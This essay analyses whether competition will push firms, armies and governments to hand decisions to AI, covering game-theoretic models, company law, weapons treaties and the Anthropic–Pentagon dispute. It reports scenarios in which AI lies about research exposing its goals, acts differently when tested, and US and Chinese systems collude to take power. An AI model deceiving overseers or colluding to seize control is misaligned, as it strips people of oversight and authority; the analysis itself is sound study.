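His greatest worry is a "flash war", like the flash crashes in which trading programs have sent share prices plunging before anyone could react. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can impose such a halt on two armies.

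The pressure may still be weak in peacetime. AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, according to a summary of the interview by its host, Rodriguez. Scharre describes a competition to adopt the technology well, not an arms race in spending. Armed forces tend to change slowly because they can't be sure what works until they fight. A war could therefore bring about a handover within months, even if years of peace had not.

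### Defence

Cotra argues in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to find and repair them in time. She expects something similar with financial fraud, propaganda and murder by drone. For the same reason, she thinks every army will come to rely on AI.

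This pressure is hard to resist because it affects even organisations that don't want to beat anyone, such as a hospital that has to keep hackers out of its records. But the argument is strongest for tasks whose purpose nobody disputes, such as repairing a hole in a bank's payment system. Filtering propaganda is different, because somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda, and a machine that decides this also controls much of what voters and ministers know. People who hand over a defensive task can therefore hand over political decisions without choosing to.

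Relying on AI for protection also has a risk that buying more tanks does not. Cotra expects rival armies to use AI systems trained in broadly similar ways. If that training gave the systems goals their owners did not intend, the systems might cooperate with each other against both governments.

AI companies already face a version of this problem. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to use AI more and more in their own safety work. Checking everything the AI does would slow that work down, but leaving some of it unchecked may give the AI the power to take over.

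### Cost

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al.) argues that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the hardware. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to software. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes it harder to return the work to humans.

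Governments have similar incentives. A human official can take bribes, build a personal power base or refuse an order, while an AI system under firm control would do none of these. Politicians might still pass laws but ask AI which ones to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

Replacing people saves the most money where decisions are frequent. Suppose a lender receives 2 million applications a year and pays $15 to have a person review each one. A rival of the same size that skips human review saves $30 million a year and can offer cheaper loans. A board that meets ten times a year costs almost nothing per customer, so firms cutting costs should remove the people who check individual decisions long before they remove the directors.

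Competition can also take a long time to eliminate those who resist handing decisions to AI. If delegating to AI makes a company grow 5 per cent a year faster than an otherwise equal rival, it will take about 14 years to become twice the rival's size. With a 50 per cent advantage, it would take less than two years. Rivals might copy the company much sooner, but only if they could tell that AI was the reason for its success.

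*Gradual Disempowerment* supports its case with theory and historical comparisons, not data on companies that have delegated decisions to AI. It proposes measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. If both figures rose fastest in the most competitive industries, that would be good evidence for premise 4.

### How leaders come to defer in *AI 2027*

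In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the handover begins with a decision about the newest AI at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Evidence emerges that the AI is lying about research that could expose its real goals, and the company and senior defence officials have to decide whether to keep using it or return to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and the people deciding would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

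In one of the scenario's two endings, they carry on. OpenBrain builds still better systems, which do brilliantly in tests. The US government then uses them throughout the armed forces and among policymakers, to improve decisions and keep ahead of China. Leaders get an adviser that seems better than their human ones, and the rivalry with China gives them a reason not to wait, though no law transfers any authority to the systems. Eventually, the American and Chinese systems cooperate to take power from both governments.

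In this scenario, the leaders' trust in test results does as much damage as the race with China. Experiments with simulated wars have shown that a model can answer very differently when told it is being tested. Better tests might have saved OpenBrain's government even with China close behind.

The scenario shows how a handover could happen, but not how likely it is. *AI 2027* describes itself as an attempt at accurate prediction, but also as only one of many possible futures, and in its other ending the company slows down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. So even the group that wrote the scenario thinks governments could slow the race.

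### A two-player example

A simple game shows when competition forces a handover. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval of their machines' decisions or delegate those decisions completely. The numbers are invented, and A's result is listed first.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. Delegating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

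Now suppose the machines make serious errors, which cut a lone delegator's result from 4 to 2.5. If A expects B to keep human approval, A does better to keep it too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Both keeping approval is now stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But both delegating is also stable, because if only one side went back to human approval, its result would drop from 2 to 1.

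What each side does then depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will delegate with probability *q*, its average results are:

- 3 − 2*q* if A keeps approval
- 2.5 − 0.5*q* if A delegates

Keeping human approval is better only if *q* is less than one-third. Two rivals who would both rather keep people in charge could therefore hand over their decisions to AI because each suspects the other will do the same.

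This version assumes that errors do no net harm when both sides delegate, perhaps because each side benefits from the other's mistakes. If errors take 1.5 points from each side in that case too, two delegators get only 0.5 each. Keeping approval is then better whatever the rival does, because it gives 3 points instead of 2.5 if the rival also keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the rival delegates. The fuller answer to Work's question is that a rival's fast, bad decisions are a reason to copy it only if the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from errors.

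So premise 4 depends on premise 3. Competition pushes organisations towards machines that decide well, but an organisation can lose out by delegating to ones that don't. The danger is that leaders overestimate their machines and delegate too soon.

Rivals who face each other repeatedly may be able to keep human approval even with the payoffs in the table. Suppose each side keeps approval until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. The side that delegates first gets 4 points once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing overall if the chance of another round is always at least one-half. But each side has to be able to see whether the other has delegated, and an inspector looking at a drone can't easily tell whether its software waits for a person's approval. The arrangement also fails if one side could win for good in a single round.

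Rivals could try to solve both problems with an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which analysts warn the US government that China will gain a dangerous advantage if America slows down alone. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees. Both could then slow down without either gaining an advantage, if each could check that the other was complying.

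### The cost of errors

A measure to limit the handover works only if it affects who really makes decisions, not just who signs them, and holds even if a rival ignores it.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to slow AI's spread wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test, as hospitals found with a tool from the company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting the doctors'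 own diagnoses.

A company that loses money through errors of this kind has a reason to stop delegating. The errors also protect a careful company from a reckless rival, as long as the rival bears the losses from its own mistakes. Where those losses fall on other people, regulators can shift them back to the company. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made it expensive. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

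States have no regulator above them, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also gets weaker as machines improve. If AI made fewer costly mistakes than people, the same market forces would favour handing decisions to it.

They do agree with the forecasters that having a person approve every decision loses most of the benefit of automation, so reviewers either approve everything automatically or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that alerts people when something goes wrong, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a system can access. People would then give up most individual decisions but keep control of the system that makes them. That would be a large handover, but not the obsolescence regime, as long as people still made the most important decisions.

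### Company law and liability

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows only human beings to be company directors, so an AI system cannot take over the board of a company there, however good its decisions are. British law requires every company to have at least one human director.

But these laws do not require directors to come up with the strategy themselves. A board could ask an AI system which company to buy and approve every recommendation without breaking the rules on who may be a director. The law would still require humans to approve decisions, but it would not ensure that they made them.

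Liability is a slightly stronger restraint. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent when they agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without properly examining the price. Directors who approve a machine's proposals without reading them could be liable on similar grounds. Those who studied the machine's analysis and asked questions would probably be safe, even if they agreed every time. The following year, Delaware also changed its law to let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness.

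Liability could even push boards towards AI. If AI systems built up a better record than executives, shareholders might sue a board that had ignored an AI system's advice and lost money. But company law has an advantage over a voluntary promise because domestic rivals have to follow it too. Foreign competitors might not, but a country could require human directors at any company doing business there.

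### Rules for autonomous weapons

Senior American officers often say that people must stay "in the loop", but Scharre points out that this isn't official US policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgment by deciding when to switch on a ship's automatic defences, without approving each shot.

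International rules are at an early stage. About 100 countries wanted binding limits on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such limits. UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years, but countries did not decide whether the rules would be binding. One diplomat who favoured new laws called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the effort had run aground.

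Even a binding treaty would cover only part of the forecast. It could require a person to approve an attack, but the talks concerned weapons, not software that plans campaigns or advises presidents. People could fire every weapon while their general followed a machine's plan in every detail. The treaty would also have little effect on countries that refused to join, and some of the largest arms producers opposed binding rules. Scharre considers a complete ban unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong.

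Politics may be a stronger barrier to handing over nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders are very unlikely to let a machine make such a decision, or even to consult one about it. The first claim is plausible, because a leader gains little by giving up the most important decision they will ever make. The second is harder to believe, because commanders already use AI to analyse intelligence and choose targets, so a president could receive AI's advice through human advisers without consulting a machine directly.

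### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI models by contract. It wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government said it could accept no restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain under two laws.

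Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled differently. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

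Anthropic's conditions would have affected real decisions, since they excluded a whole type of weapon, but competition allowed the Pentagon to avoid them. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other systems. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. A company that refuses on its own gets the worst result in the two-player example, while its customer can go elsewhere.

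Anthropic's argument that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons would also no longer apply if AI improved enough. Its objection to surveillance rests on people's rights, so better technology would not remove it.

The government wanted officials, not a supplier, to decide how to use the technology. That is a claim to human control, but it could make the armed forces more dependent on AI. A presidential memo in June required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying models that US forces rely on. This prevents a company from switching off a model during a battle, but it might also delay the repair of a dangerous fault that the company discovers. The government's own lawyers told the court that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like ordinary hardware, so the government may struggle to find such faults itself.

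The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

### Building the limit into the model

Developers could instead train models to leave control with people. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* describes a draft code that Microsoft published for its models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if they can only complete it by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

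Such a code would restrict what the model does, but not how much its owner delegates to it. A model that always accepts shutdown could still make every important decision at a company where nobody wanted to shut it down. The code could still preserve the owner's ability to take decisions back. This is valuable because a board that discovers it has delegated too much can then correct its mistake.

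Competition might weaken this limit less than it weakened Anthropic's. A model that refuses to break rules will sometimes lose to one that doesn't, but most companies don't want an agent that sends false invoices in their name, so they have their own reasons to prefer a model that follows the rules. An army that feared defeat might be more willing than a company to give up the limit.

### Less than a year?

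Cotra guessed in 2023 that the obsolescence regime would arrive less than a year after AI took over all AI research. Institutions have sometimes changed much more slowly than that, especially armed forces. Steckler (2026), who once commanded a US Army company, notes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. But some organisations have recently changed how they use AI within months.

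| Change | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity brings large productivity gains in factories | Nearly 40 years after the first central power station | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| US Army cavalry gives up horses | About 30 years after they became obsolete | Steckler |
| 40% of US adults use generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of work hours | About 2 years | Knight First Amendment Institute |
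| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rises from a few per cent to over 80% | 16 months | Chan and colleagues |
| The Pentagon moves 90% of classified AI work away from Anthropic | About 6 months | Constantin |

The slow changes required new buildings, equipment or ways of working. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged them around production lines. The two fastest changes happened in organisations that already used AI heavily and only had to use it more or switch suppliers.

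Letting a machine make strategic decisions could resemble either kind of change. It needs little new equipment, since a general could send a machine's plan to pilots who fly aircraft from the 1970s. Old equipment is therefore more likely to delay robot armies than to keep generals making the plans. But leaders have to trust the machine. Because large decisions take years to show results, a board that delegated them within a year would have to rely on tests and the machine's success with smaller decisions.

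How quickly companies hand decisions to AI matters as much as the first examples of their doing so. Suppose that when AI research becomes fully automated, 2 per cent of large companies let AI make their most important decisions. For that share to reach half within a year, it would have to double about every two and a half months. If it doubled once a year, it would take between four and five years to reach half.

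Organisations could start adapting earlier, because AI takes over research gradually and companies can use each new model as it appears. A few years of good advice might persuade many boards before research is fully automated. Even so, Cotra's guess looks much more plausible for AI companies and for quick, easily measured decisions than for most boards and governments.

### If one company or country gets far ahead

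The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Cotra argues that the same gap would matter far more in an intelligence explosion. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months behind would be behind by 30 months of progress at today's pace. The leader's AI might then be so much stronger that no other system could defend against it, and people would have to rely on that AI (Claude, for instance) to protect them from itself.

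A company with a lead like this has no close rival, so it can keep human review even if the review is slow. Everyone else becomes more dependent on it, because they have to buy its AI or do without protection. People might therefore keep making the most important decisions, but they would be a few people at one company.

So far, governments have had considerable power over AI companies. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. The Pentagon was also able to replace Anthropic within months, but only because other companies had models that were nearly as good. If Anthropic had been the equivalent of several years ahead, replacing it would have left the Pentagon with much worse AI than a rival country might have.

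Steckler doubts that superior AI would turn into military power so easily. He is writing about AI that seizes power for itself, but a company with hostile plans would face many of the same obstacles. It would have to take over existing weapons, build its own or persuade armed forces not to fight. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People guard and operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Building a new arsenal would give other people time to notice and respond.

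His description fits today's armed forces, while Cotra worries about forces that already depend on AI. They therefore disagree largely about how quickly armies will automate, and the evidence on military adoption supports Steckler in the short term. His argument is weaker when applied to persuasion and threats, which don't require factories. A company whose AI protected a country's banks, power stations and military networks could put great pressure on its government just by threatening to withdraw the AI.

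Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, so that none gains this much power. But a close race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody could keep a much stronger one secret. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. Before the leading company became too powerful to inspect, outside inspectors would have to check that companies were following both rules.
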